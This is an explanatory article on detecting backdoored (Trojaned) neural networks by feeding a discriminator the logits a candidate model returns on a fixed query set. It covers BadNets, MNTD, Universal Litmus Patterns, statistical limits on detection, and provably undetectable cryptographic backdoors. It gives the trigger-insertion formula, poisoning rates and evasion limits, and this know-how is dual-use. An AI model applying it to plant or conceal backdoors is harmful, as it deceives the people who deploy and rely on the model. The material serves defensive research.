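# Using a discriminator network to check a model's logits before deployment

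## What is the discriminator asked to decide?

Organisations often use neural networks that they downloaded from public repositories, bought from vendors or rented through a cloud service, and few can see how these networks were trained. One way to check such a network before deployment is to send it a fixed set of inputs, record the raw scores it returns, and pass these to a second, much smaller network that estimates how likely it is that someone tampered with the first. The second network is the discriminator, which some papers call a meta-classifier. The network under inspection is the candidate model, the fixed inputs are the query set, and the trusted model or models whose scores serve as the standard are the reference.

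Buyers who want this check tend to ask whether a model is "genuine". That word covers several questions, which can have different answers and need different references for comparison.

### Logits, backdoors and triggers

The last layer of a classifier produces one number, called a logit, for each class. A higher logit means stronger support for its class. Logits can be negative and need not add up to any particular total. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, then dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

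A road-sign classifier with three classes (stop, speed limit and warning) might produce logits of 4.0, 1.0 and 0.0 for a photograph of a stop sign. Softmax exponentiates these to get 54.6, 2.7 and 1.0, then divides each by their sum, 58.3, to give probabilities of 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. Adding 10 to every logit would leave the probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between logits. A tester who receives probabilities can therefore recover those differences by taking logarithms, but not the logits' actual values. A language model works the same way but produces far more logits, one for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary.

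The road signs come from the first demonstration of a backdoor in an image classifier. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a sign detector on US traffic images. In part of the training set, they pasted a yellow square, roughly the size of a Post-it note, onto stop signs and relabelled those images as speed-limit signs. The network learned this association along with its ordinary task, and classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. The team then stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled the photograph a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence, which logits of 1.0, 4.2 and 0.0 would give.

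A backdoored model, or Trojaned model, behaves normally except when a hidden trigger appears in its input. The trigger here is a sticker, but in other models it can be a word, a phrase or some other condition.

Accuracy tests miss the backdoor because buyers run them on held-out data that contains no stickers. On clean photographs, the backdoored detector averaged 89.3%, against 90.0% for an honestly trained one, and a version with a picture of a flower as its trigger averaged 90.2%. The taxonomy of attacks from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes poisoning that degrades a whole model, which shows up in ordinary performance metrics, from backdoor poisoning, which affects only a small set of inputs. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that outsources the training of a loan classifier.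 The bank can confirm that the classifier is accurate on a sample of applicants, but the contractor can still sell customers a tip on how to alter the last few digits of the amount they request so that the classifier always approves them.

Logits are a natural place to look for signs of a backdoor. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that when an input contains the trigger, a backdoored model's final-layer logits show unusually high confidence in a wrong label. The tester does not have the trigger, so the method works only if the tampering also leaves some trace in the logits for other inputs.

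### What the tester can reach

Anyone can upload a fine-tuned language model to a public repository and call it safe. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, 2026) describes a person who downloads such a model without the training data, a clean original to compare the weights with, or any idea what the trigger might be. That person can still send inputs and look at the outputs, which security researchers call black-box access. They also have the weights, which some detection methods examine directly. A customer of a cloud service has only the outputs, and *ArcGen* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) notes that suppliers often treat a model's internals as intellectual property.

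Black-box testers differ in how much of a model's output they can see. *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) assumes that the tester receives a probability for every class. NIST divides attackers who query a model into those who obtain confidence scores or logits and those who obtain only the final label, and the same division applies to testers. Most commercial language-model services fall in between. Of the eleven listed in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) as of March 2025, two returned log-probabilities (the logarithms of the softmax probabilities) for the 20 most likely tokens, three for the top five, two for only the top one, and four returned none. A logit discriminator is therefore much better suited to a model that the tester can run than to one behind a commercial interface.

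A discriminator of this kind checks only the finished model, once, before deployment. Input-level methods look for a trigger in each input while the model is in service, so they have to run every time. Dataset-level methods search the training data for poisoned examples, so they need access to that data and cannot catch an attacker who edited the weights directly. TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on backdoor detection, concentrated on finished models because organisations that acquire them from third parties rarely see the training data, as Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) report in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*. Xu and colleagues add that checking the finished model reduces overhead, because the owner can run a model that passes with no further checks. That holds only if the detector never misses a backdoor, and Reese and colleagues warn that a miss is always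 possible.

### Three meanings of "genuine"

The discriminator can be asked to decide whether a candidate is the model its supplier names, using a trusted copy of that model as the reference. Cai and colleagues treat this as a statistical test. The starting hypothesis is that the supplier's outputs follow the same distribution as the reference's for every prompt, and the auditor looks for evidence against it. When Cai and colleagues trained classifiers on text alone to tell models from versions compressed to 8-bit numbers, accuracy stayed near 50%, no better than chance. Log-probabilities gave a much stronger signal, but they also shifted a little when the same model ran on different hardware or software.

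Honest suppliers add further variation by choosing their own sampling temperature (a setting that controls randomness), repetition penalties and default instructions, usually without documenting them. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, therefore replaces the single reference with a set of 16 to 19 legitimate configurations of the named model in each test condition. It sets its alarm threshold so that no configuration in the set raises a false alarm more than about 5% of the time. On 26 honest services whose settings the auditor did not know, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%.

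A deployed model that matches the trusted copy may still contain a backdoor. If the publisher planted a trigger before release, both copies contain it and agree on every query. A mismatch is also weak evidence of tampering, since a compressed substitute is not the model the customer paid for but may contain no backdoor.

**Does the candidate behave like clean models trained for the same task?** The tester compares the candidate with a collection of clean models and need not know which model it claims to be. A discriminator trained only on such a collection, which flags whatever looks unlike it, is a one-class detector. Clean models differ from one another, so the detector can flag a clean model just because its design is unfamiliar. Yang and colleagues trained clean classifiers of six architectures on German road signs and measured accuracies from 92.3% to 97.0%. When they plotted the outputs,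 different architectures occupied separate regions. The detector can also miss a backdoored model, which behaves normally on nearly all inputs because its maker needs it to pass inspection.

**Does the candidate contain a trigger?** Clean models alone are a weak reference for this question because they include no examples of tampering. Most discriminators therefore also learn from shadow models, which are clean and backdoored networks that the defender trains as labelled examples. The discriminator still only estimates whether the candidate's logits on these queries look more like those of known backdoored models than those of clean ones, and a new kind of backdoor may resemble neither.

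More training also cannot enable a discriminator to detect every backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a malicious trainer can add to any model a backdoor that responds only to inputs carrying a valid digital signature. Without the secret key, it is computationally infeasible to find even one input on which the altered model and the original differ, so a discriminator that works from queries would receive the same logits from both. For certain simple networks, they proved that even access to the full weights and training data does not make the backdoor detectable. These constructions are theoretical, and cruder backdoors created by doctoring the training data often leave traces. Still, the proof means that passing the discriminator's check does not establish that a model has no trigger. The TrojAI programme later widened its work from detecting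 backdoors to neutralising them, and Reese and colleagues cite the Goldwasser result as one influence on that change.

Reese and colleagues describe "natural" Trojans, which are shortcuts that an honestly trained model picks up by itself, such as always associating cows with grassy backgrounds. An attacker can exploit these much like planted ones. So a candidate can be the named model, trained in good faith, and still have a pattern that reliably fools it. Even if someone could prove that a candidate had no trigger, it might still be a cheaper substitute for the named model, or a bad model.

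### The check from start to finish

Xu and colleagues ran the whole procedure at a small scale in 2019. In one task, recognising handwritten digits, clean candidates averaged 98.47% accuracy and backdoored ones 98.35%, while the trigger worked 99.76% of the time, so measuring accuracy would not have exposed the backdoor.

The tester first chooses the queries. Xu and colleagues started with ten queries of random noise and adjusted them during training until the outputs separated clean shadow models from backdoored ones. None of the queries had to contain the candidate's trigger. The tester then sends them to the candidate. With ten classes, each query yields ten numbers, which are joined into a list of 100. The discriminator, a two-layer network, turns that list into a single score, which is higher for a more suspicious candidate. If the score is above a threshold, the tester holds the candidate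 back or examines it by other means. Otherwise, the candidate passes this check. Where to put the threshold depends on how common backdoored models are and how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

Suppose someone tests a discriminator on seven models whose history is known. The three backdoored models score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the four clean ones score 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, the discriminator catches two of the three backdoored models and wrongly flags one of the four clean ones, a false positive rate of 25%. With a threshold of 0.65, it still catches two, and the false positive rate falls to zero. With a threshold of 0.35, it catches all three, with a false positive rate of 25%.

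The AUC (area under the curve) summarizes the scores without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a random backdoored model scores as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The example has twelve pairs of one backdoored and one clean model. The backdoored model scores higher in every pair except the one where it scores 0.4 and the clean model scores 0.6, so the AUC is 11/12, or about 0.92.

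On the digit task with small patches as triggers, Xu and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.998 for a discriminator trained on both clean and backdoored shadow models. Their one-class detector reached only 0.62 on the same task, so in that test, looking unlike clean models was a poor indicator of containing a trigger. However, Yang and colleagues found in 2025 that the AUC of the method trained on both kinds of model fell from 0.98 to about 0.5 on road-sign models whose architecture was missing from its training.

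TrojAI first ranked detectors with a measure that heavily penalised confident mistakes, and Reese and colleagues report that teams spent much of their time adjusting how confident their scores looked. The programme then switched to AUC, which removed that incentive because it depends only on the order of the scores. For the same reason, a buyer cannot use AUC to work out how many clean models a given threshold would reject. In the seven-model example, the AUC is 0.92 whether the threshold gives a false positive rate of zero or 25%.

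## How much can a set of logits reveal?

An AUC measures how well one discriminator did on one collection of models. Probability theory also gives an upper limit on how well any possible discriminator could do, and that limit depends only on how much the logits from the two sources overlap.

Suppose a tester receives logits from a candidate and a reference, mixed in equal numbers and without labels, and has to sort them by source. Let z be the logits from one query, or any number computed from them. Let p(z) be the probability (strictly, the probability density) that the candidate produces z, and q(z) the same for the reference.

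### The best possible discriminator

The discriminator reads z and outputs D(z), a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability that z came from the candidate. Its usual training objective is binary cross-entropy, which charges −log D(z) when z did come from the candidate and −log(1 − D(z)) when it came from the reference. A score of 0.9 costs 0.11 if it points to the right source and 2.30 if it points to the wrong one, so confident mistakes are expensive. The average loss over both sources is

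L = −½ E_p[log D(z)] − ½ E_q[log(1 − D(z))],

where E_p and E_q are averages over the candidate's logits and the reference's.

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, used the same objective with its sign reversed, for a game in which a second network learns to fool the discriminator, and found the best D in a few lines. A discriminator of unlimited flexibility can choose its output separately for each z. At any one z, it does best with the value y that maximises p(z) log y + q(z) log(1 − y). The slope of that expression is p(z)/y − q(z)/(1 − y), which falls steadily as y rises and reaches zero at a single point:

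D(z) = p(z) / (p(z) + q(z)).

If the candidate produces a logit vector z three times as often as the reference does, the discriminator's best score for z is 0.75. If the two distributions are identical, the best score is always 0.5 and the loss is log 2, about 0.693. A loss that stays near 0.693 on fresh data means that the discriminator has not learned to distinguish the candidate's logits from the reference's.

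The formula assumes equal numbers of examples from each source. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the general version, which multiplies each density by its source's share of the examples. A score of 0.9 therefore means a 90% probability only when the two sources appear in the same proportions as in training.

### From overlap to accuracy

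To turn scores into verdicts, the tester picks a set A of possible logits and answers "candidate" whenever z falls inside it. Write P(A) and Q(A) for the probabilities that the candidate's and the reference's logits land in A. The tester is right about the candidate with probability P(A) and about the reference with probability 1 − Q(A), so the overall accuracy is

½ P(A) + ½ (1 − Q(A)) = ½ + ½ (P(A) − Q(A)).

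The best A includes every z that the candidate produces more often than the reference, which makes P(A) − Q(A) as large as possible. That largest difference is the total variation distance, or TV. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap, and the best possible accuracy is ½ + TV/2. A TV of 0.2 limits accuracy to 60%, however large the network. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) applies the same bound to backdoor detection, where it sets a minimum error rate of ½ − TV/2.

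The bound also gives a minimum for TV based on a discriminator's accuracy. If the true accuracy is 60%, TV is at least 0.2. *Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance* (2024) shows that estimating TV this way falls short of the real distance by twice the discriminator's excess error, meaning its error rate minus the best achievable one. An accuracy of 50% could therefore mean that the two sources match or that the network is too weak to find the difference.

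### A worked example

The gap between a classifier's two largest logits determines how much more probable its top answer is than the runner-up. A gap of 5.0 makes the top answer about 148 times as probable, and a gap of 4.5 about 90 times. Suppose the gap is normally distributed over randomly chosen inputs, with a mean of 5.0 in the reference model and 4.5 in the candidate, and a standard deviation of 1 in both.

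The two densities cross at 4.75, so the best rule is to answer "candidate" below that point and "reference" above it. Each mean lies a quarter of a standard deviation from the threshold, on the correct side, so a draw from either normal distribution falls on the correct side 59.9% of the time. One query therefore gives about 60% accuracy, and the total variation distance (TV) is about 0.20.

More independent queries help because their likelihood ratios multiply. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) points out that the discriminator's odds, D/(1 − D), equal the likelihood ratio p(z)/q(z) up to a known constant, which is 1 when the sources are equally common. A single gap of 4.4 gives odds of only 1.19 to 1 in favour of the candidate, a score of 0.54. Sixteen independent gaps that average 4.4 give odds of 1.19^16, or about 16 to 1, a score of 0.94.

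The average of sixteen gaps has a standard deviation of 1/4, while the means remain 0.5 apart. Each mean is now one standard deviation from the threshold, so accuracy rises to 84%. *Black-box model classification under the discriminative factorization* (Helm, Ohata and Priebe, 2026) gives the general rule. When two normal distributions have equal spread and means Δ standard deviations apart, the smallest possible error is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds Δ/2. The table applies this rule to the example and to a difference one-tenth as large.

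| Independent queries | Best accuracy, means 0.5 apart | Best accuracy, means 0.05 apart |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.9% | 51.0% |
| 16 | 84.1% | 54.0% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 59.9% |
| 1,600 | almost 100% | 84.1% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 99.4% |

The query counts in the table assume independent inputs. Repeating an input adds no information if the model computes the same logits every time, and sixteen near-identical photographs add little more than one does. A tester who sends the same inputs to both models and subtracts the results cancels much of the variation between inputs, and may need fewer queries than the table lists.

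### The classifier two-sample test

In practice, testers do not know p or q. They have two sets of logits and want to know whether both came from the same distribution. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) analyses a simple method, which it traces to a 2003 proposal by Friedman. The tester labels one set 0 and the other 1, shuffles them together and splits the result, for instance in half. The tester then trains a classifier on one part, measures its accuracy on the other, and calculates how often guessing would do as well.

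If both piles come from the same distribution, the classifier's accuracy on n test examples is approximately normal with mean 1/2 and variance 1/(4n). For 100 test examples, the standard deviation is five percentage points, so an accuracy above about 58% would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. A classifier with a true accuracy of 60%, as in the one-query example, would exceed that threshold in about 64% of tests. With 200 test examples, the threshold falls to about 56%, and the same classifier would exceed it in about 89% of tests.

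Examples used for training cannot also be used for the test. Lopez-Paz and Oquab describe the split as a trade-off, since a more flexible classifier can find subtler differences but needs more training examples, which leaves fewer to confirm those differences. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) adds that counting right and wrong answers is a coarse measure that reduces the test's power somewhat. Using the scores themselves, as in the multiplication of odds above, keeps more information.

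A positive result shows that the piles differ, but not by how much. In two synthetic comparisons by Lu and colleagues, the classifier reached 53.1% and 64.9% accuracy, yet both comparisons gave a p-value of 0.012, because the number of random reshuffles in the test limited how small the p-value could get. Michel and Näf (2020), in *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance*, argue that rejecting "same distribution" is often uninformative, since two real sources are seldom exactly alike, and propose also reporting a lower bound on TV. A basic bound is easy to compute. If a classifier scores 60% on 1,000 test examples, a standard inequality puts its true accuracy above 56.1% with 95% confidence, so TV is at least 0.12.

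### Backdoors that leave the logits unchanged

If a backdoored model returns the same logits as a clean one on every query the tester sends, the total variation (TV) distance between their logits is zero and the discriminator's best possible accuracy is 50%.

Even a simple backdoor can come close to that position. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) considers models that match a safe model exactly except on trigger inputs. If a random query contains the trigger with probability ε, then m queries all miss it with probability (1 − ε)^m. For a trigger that appears once in 10,000 queries, a thousand queries miss it 90% of the time, which caps any discriminator at about 55% accuracy. A tester needs about 30,000 queries for a 95% chance of hitting the trigger at least once. For a specific sticker or an odd phrase, ε is likely to be far smaller than 1 in 10,000,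 so the tester must rely on traces of the backdoor in the logits for ordinary inputs.

Pichler and colleagues proved a broader limit. They consider an attacker who replaces part of the training data, and a detector that receives the trained weights and some clean samples. If the data can take infinitely many values, every detector designed without assumptions about the attacker does no better than guessing on some combination of clean data and backdoor. This holds even if the detector also receives the training set. For data that can take only finitely many values, they calculated how large the training set would have to be, and found universal detection infeasible for all but the smallest tabular datasets. They add that detectors can still work against particular attacks. A detector needs some assumption about the attacker, and shadow models supply one because they contain only the kinds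 of backdoor that the defender thought to include.

The cryptographic backdoors described earlier are even better protected, because they rely on a secret key. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) showed that an attacker cannot create this kind of protection by mislabelling training examples alone. If training on labelled examples can teach a model which inputs are triggers, a defender can learn the same rule from no more labelled examples than the attacker used, so a rule too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard for the attacker to install. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attack and the defender's reconstruction both succeeded when the secret rule was easy, and both stayed at chance when it was hard.

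That does restrict attackers, but it is of limited help to someone inspecting logits. Kaneko's defender has the model's weights and labelled trigger examples, and the theorem concerns reconstructing a known backdoor, whereas the tester is still trying to find out whether one exists. The theorem also doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights directly. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, prove that when the correct labels follow certain simple mathematical rules, a defender can remove a backdoor without knowing whether it is there.

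### Harmless differences

The right-hand column of the table shows why a detectable difference is weak evidence of tampering. A shift of 0.05 in the average gap would not matter to most users, but 10,000 independent queries are enough to detect it with 99.4% accuracy. Any difference above zero can be detected with enough queries, and legitimate retraining almost always produces one.

*Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025) found that a different random seed is enough to make a language model's text distinguishable at better than chance. Suzuki, Ri and Takase trained three models, each with a billion parameters, on the same data with the same settings, changing only the seed, which fixes the starting weights and the order of the data. The models scored nearly the same on standard benchmarks, but a classifier that read one passage of generated text identified its source 46% of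 the time, against 33% for guessing. A classifier that used only word counts was right 44.5% of the time.

These classifiers used only text, which carries less detail than logits. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent models the single letter "x" and recorded the log-probabilities for the first token of the reply. That was enough to detect a single step of fine-tuning. Their test is meant to show customers whether a service has changed its model. It doesn't identify the cause of a change, which could be new hardware, a legitimate update or a backdoor.

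### Why the number of models matters more

Suppose a tester collects a million logits from one clean model and a million from one backdoored model. A discriminator could learn to separate the two sets almost perfectly. But it would have learned how these two networks differ, including differences caused by their random seeds, the order of their training data and anything else that varies between training runs. The tester couldn't tell from these logits alone which differences come from the backdoor.

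Suppose the total variance of the gap in the worked example is still 1, but half of it comes from the choice of input and half from the model. Each model then has its own average gap, and these averages are scattered around 5.0 for clean models and 4.5 for backdoored ones. More queries measure a model's own average more precisely by averaging out the variation between inputs, but that average may still be unusual for its kind. One query still gives 60% accuracy, sixteen now give 63%, and an unlimited number would give 64%.

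Even that figure holds only if the tester knows the averages of 5.0 and 4.5, which the tester has to estimate from example models. With one model of each kind and unlimited queries, the backdoored model has a 31% chance of having the larger gap, in which case the discriminator learns the rule backwards. With ten of each, the group averages have about a 6% chance of being in the wrong order, and with fifty of each the chance is negligible.

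Helm and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. The failure rate fell as they added queries, then levelled off at a rate that depended on the number of labelled models. In one case, a model's class depended on ten hidden yes-or-no traits, which allow 1,024 combinations. With only 100 labelled models, the classifier failed to beat chance about half the time, however many queries they used.

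A tester who chooses queries well needs fewer of them. The same team fine-tuned 100 copies of a small language model, half of them on data that included questions about politics, and tried to identify that half from the models' written answers. Five questions about politics separated the groups much better than five on unrelated subjects. Error also fell as the number of labelled models grew, whichever questions the team used.

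To find out whether a discriminator recognises tampering in general, a tester therefore has to apply the two-sample test to whole models, keeping all the logits from a given model on the same side of the split. The sample size is then the number of held-out models. With twenty of them, half backdoored, the discriminator has to classify at least 15 correctly to pass at the 5% level, since guessing would get 14 or more right about 6% of the time. The number of queries per model doesn't change this threshold.

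## How is a discriminator trained to recognise backdoored models?

Training a discriminator requires many example models whose history is known, and testers rarely have them. In 2019, Xu and colleagues trained their own, 4,096 for each main task, in a method they called Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD). Kolouri, Saha and colleagues developed a similar method, *Universal Litmus Patterns* (2020), at about the same time. Both teams worked with networks far smaller than most that organisations deploy today. Later detectors, which keep some parts of the design and replace others, have superseded both methods.

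### Shadow models from a small dataset

MNTD assumes that the defender has some clean, labelled data for the candidate's task, but much less than the candidate's maker had. In the experiments, the attacker had half of each training set and the defender had a separate 2%. For MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the attacker had 30,000 images and the defender had 1,200.

From this small share, the defender trained 2,048 clean shadow models, which differed only in their random starting weights, and 2,048 backdoored ones. Most were worse at their task than the candidates, which is realistic because a defender who could train an equally good model would have little reason to download one. Clean shadow models averaged 95.1% accuracy on digits, compared with 98.5% for clean candidates. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the averages were 39.3% and 61.3%.

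The method therefore relies on backdoors leaving similar traces in weak and strong networks. They seem to have done so here, since the discriminator still reached an AUC of 0.92 on CIFAR-10 models with small patches as triggers. In the main experiments, the shadow models also had the same architecture as the candidate models.

### Sampling the attacks

The defender doesn't know which trigger an attacker would choose, so each backdoored shadow model gets a different, randomly drawn one. Xu and colleagues call this jumbo learning. They describe a trigger with one formula, which turns a clean input x into a triggered input x′ and replaces its label:

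x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·((1 − α)t + αx),  y′ = y_t.

The mask m is 1 for pixels the trigger covers and 0 elsewhere. The pattern t gives the trigger's pixel values, and y_t is the label the attacker wants. The transparency α controls how much of the original image shows through, from 0 for an opaque trigger to 1 for an invisible one.

For example, a pixel inside the mask might have a brightness of 0.2 where the trigger has a brightness of 1.0. If α is 0, the pixel becomes 1.0, and if α is 0.6, it becomes 0.4 × 1.0 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.52. A pixel outside the mask stays at 0.2. The same formula can therefore describe an opaque sticker or a faint pattern spread over the whole picture. For sound recordings, the mask marks a stretch of time instead of an area.

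For images, the defender drew the settings from these ranges:

| Setting | Small trigger (80% of draws) | Whole-image trigger (20% of draws) |
|---|---|---|
| Mask m | A square of 2×2 to 5×5 pixels, anywhere in the image | Every pixel |
| Pattern t | Random brightness for each pixel | Random brightness for each pixel |
| Transparency α | 0 in a quarter of cases, otherwise 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.8 to 0.95 |
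| Target label y_t | Any class, with equal probability | Any class, with equal probability |
| Poisoning rate p | 5% to 50% | 5% to 50% |

After drawing a setting, the defender picks a share p of the clean images at random and adds a copy of each to the dataset, with the trigger inserted and the label changed. For a dataset of 1,200 digits, this adds between 60 and 600 images. The defender trains a network on the enlarged dataset, then repeats the process with new settings until there are 2,048 backdoored models. For film reviews, the trigger was a random phrase of one or two words.

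These draws don't cover every kind of backdoor. Each sampled trigger sends all inputs to a single class, and each backdoor comes from doctored training data. An attacker could instead make the trigger shift each input's predicted class to the next one, or edit a trained model's weights. Xu and colleagues point out that the defender can add new kinds of attack to the draw once researchers know of them.

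Only the backdoored shadow models were trained on data containing a trigger, so the discriminator could learn to detect exposure to a trigger instead of a backdoor. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) notes that the TrojAI programme included clean models whose training data contained the trigger with the correct labels. When Petrowitsch and colleagues trained similar controls for language models, two results that had looked like detections turned out not to be. Adding such controls to the clean shadow models would be a sensible precaution.

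### From logits to a score

The discriminator can't take a whole network as its input, so the defender first turns each shadow model into a fixed-length list of numbers. MNTD concatenates the model's outputs on ten queries, which gives 100 numbers if there are ten classes. For every model, the 37th number is the score for the seventh class on the fourth query.

The classes are in the same order in every model trained for the task, so a given position in the logits refers to the same class in each model. *Deep Linear Probe Generators for Weight Space Learning* (Kahana, Horwitz and colleagues, 2024) explains that the order of the neurons within a layer, by contrast, is arbitrary. Two networks can compute exactly the same function with their neurons in different orders, so the same position in their lists of weights can mean different things.

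The discriminator's first layer computes many weighted sums of the 100 numbers and passes them through a simple nonlinear function. Its second and final layer combines the results into one score. The defender trains the discriminator with the binary cross-entropy loss described earlier, but each training example is a whole model, labelled 1 if it is backdoored and 0 if it is clean. Xu and colleagues used ten queries throughout and found that the exact number made little difference.

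### Tuning the queries

The simplest way to choose queries is to generate ten images of random noise, record every shadow model's outputs once, and train only the discriminator. Xu and colleagues call the results "not bad", but outputs for arbitrary inputs may contain little trace of the backdoor.

Kolouri and colleagues compared noise images with tuned queries on CIFAR-10 models. Their discriminator had an AUC of 0.59 with ten noise images, barely better than guessing, and close to 1 with ten tuned queries. On the easier digit models, it reached 0.86 with noise images alone.

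Tuning treats the pixels of the queries as adjustable numbers, just like the discriminator's weights. The defender looks for the queries x₁ to x_k and the weights θ that together minimise the total loss over the shadow models:

Σᵢ L(D_θ(fᵢ(x₁), …, fᵢ(x_k)), bᵢ).

Here fᵢ is the i-th shadow model, bᵢ is its label, D_θ is the discriminator and L is the cross-entropy loss.

The defender starts with queries made of random noise, runs them through a shadow model, passes the joined outputs to the discriminator and computes the loss. Backpropagation then uses the chain rule to calculate how a small change in each pixel would affect the outputs and, through them, the loss. The defender adjusts the pixels and the discriminator's weights slightly to reduce the loss, keeps the shadow models fixed, and repeats the process.

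For example, suppose brightening one pixel by 0.1 raises the logit for "7" by 0.3 in most backdoored shadow models but only by 0.1 in clean ones. If the discriminator already gives a higher backdoor score to models with a high logit for "7", brightening the pixel moves the two groups' logits 0.2 further apart, so the next update will tend to brighten it.

The backward calculation needs the internal weights of the shadow models, which the defender has from training them. Testing the candidate only requires sending it the finished queries and reading its outputs, so black-box access is enough.

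Gradients can tune image and sound queries in small steps, but they can't turn one word into another this way. For film reviews, Xu and colleagues instead tuned the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the network. The tester has to feed these queries in after the candidate's first layer, which requires more than black-box access.

Tuning the queries does not always help either. Kahana and colleagues also tried it on other questions about networks. In one test, each network had memorised a single picture of a garment, and the task was to name the type of garment. Accuracy was 80.8% with 128 tuned queries and 85.6% with 128 randomly placed ones. The team suspected that the tuned queries had overfitted to the training networks. Accuracy rose to 87.7% when they produced all the queries from one shared generator, which limited how freely each query could vary.

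This doesn't contradict the CIFAR-10 result, because the tasks and random inputs were different. But it means a tester should compare tuned queries with a reasonable untuned set, on models that weren't used for the tuning.

It is also unclear how much ten queries can establish. *Finite Probes Suffice* (Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for networks with q weights built from sufficiently smooth functions, almost any 2q + 1 queries can distinguish any two that behave differently. For this guarantee, a network with a million weights would need about two million queries.

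No finite set of queries is enough to identify a network exactly if it uses ReLU, a common function that replaces negative numbers with zero. For any such set, someone can build two networks that agree on every query but differ in a narrow gap between queries. The image classifiers in the MNTD experiments used ReLU. Sorting models into two groups is much easier than identifying them exactly, so ten queries may be enough for that, but they leave nearly all of the candidate's behaviour unexamined.

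### Universal Litmus Patterns

Kolouri and colleagues also trained the queries and the discriminator together. Their name for the queries, litmus patterns, compares them to the paper strips that chemists use to test for acid. Their objective adds a penalty on the queries themselves:

Σₙ L(h(g(fₙ(z₁), …, fₙ(z_M))), cₙ) + λ Σₘ R(zₘ).

The queries are z₁ to z_M, and cₙ records whether model n has a backdoor. The function g joins the model's logits into one list, and the classifier h turns this list into a probability that the model is backdoored. R measures how rough a query is, and λ sets the weight given to roughness.

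The roughness measure, total variation, adds up the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. A row of pixels with values 0, 1, 0, 1 has a total variation of 3, while 0, 0, 1, 1 has 1, so the penalty favours smooth patches over speckle. This measure is unrelated to the total variation distance between two sets of logits.

The team also tried averaging the logits over all the queries, or keeping only the largest value for each class. With ten queries and ten classes, either option shrinks the list from 100 numbers to ten. Neither did better than joining the logits from all the queries, and some versions did worse.

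The classifier h is simpler than MNTD's. It computes one weighted sum of the logits for "clean" and another for "backdoored", then applies softmax. It can add up evidence from separate logits but, unlike a two-layer network, it can't respond to particular combinations of them, so detection depends more on the queries.

Kolouri and colleagues applied dropout to the shadow models so that the queries would work on varied networks. Dropout switches off a random selection of neurons during training, so each pass uses a slightly different network. A fixed collection of models can then imitate a larger and more varied one with almost no extra computation, much as flipping or rotating pictures adds variety to an image training set. The team didn't report how much dropout contributed by itself.

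The researchers trained about 2,000 networks for most datasets, half of them backdoored. The triggers came from a set of 20 handmade patches, ten for training the discriminator and ten for testing it. Each backdoor made a network misclassify inputs from one particular class as one other class, whereas MNTD's sampled triggers worked on inputs from any class. According to the team, the method works because each tuned query becomes a collage of many possible triggers, and a backdoored network reacts to whichever part resembles its own trigger.

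Kolouri and colleagues present their method as needing no access to the training data, which is true of the inspection, but someone first has to train hundreds of shadow models for the same task. On most of the datasets, their shadow models were about as accurate as the best networks of the time, and reaching that accuracy takes a lot of data. The 2% that MNTD uses is closer to what a buyer is likely to have.

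MNTD and Universal Litmus Patterns both join a model's outputs into a list whose length depends on the number of classes, so neither trained discriminator can accept a candidate model with a different number of classes. Both can accept a different architecture with the same classes, although they may not classify it accurately. A survey, *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), overstates the difference between the two methods by describing MNTD as tied to a fixed output size and Universal Litmus Patterns as able to handle other architectures. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* addresses the size problem by pooling logits into a common format, so that one discriminator can learn from models built for different language tasks.

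### Training on clean models alone

Xu and colleagues also built a version of MNTD that uses no backdoored shadow models. This one-class detector gives high scores to models that resemble the clean ones, and the tester flags candidates with low scores. Its training minimises

½‖θ‖ + (1/ν) · (1/m) Σᵢ max(0, ρ − D_θ(vᵢ)) − ρ,

where vᵢ is the joined output of clean shadow model i, m is now the number of clean shadow models, and ρ is a threshold that the training also adjusts. If ρ is 2.0, a clean model that scores 2.5 adds nothing to the sum and one that scores 1.6 adds 0.4. The final −ρ rewards a high threshold, which pushes the clean models' scores up. The term ‖θ‖ measures the size of the discriminator's weights, and stops it from raising every score just by making its weights larger. The constant ν sets how costly it is for a clean model to fall short.

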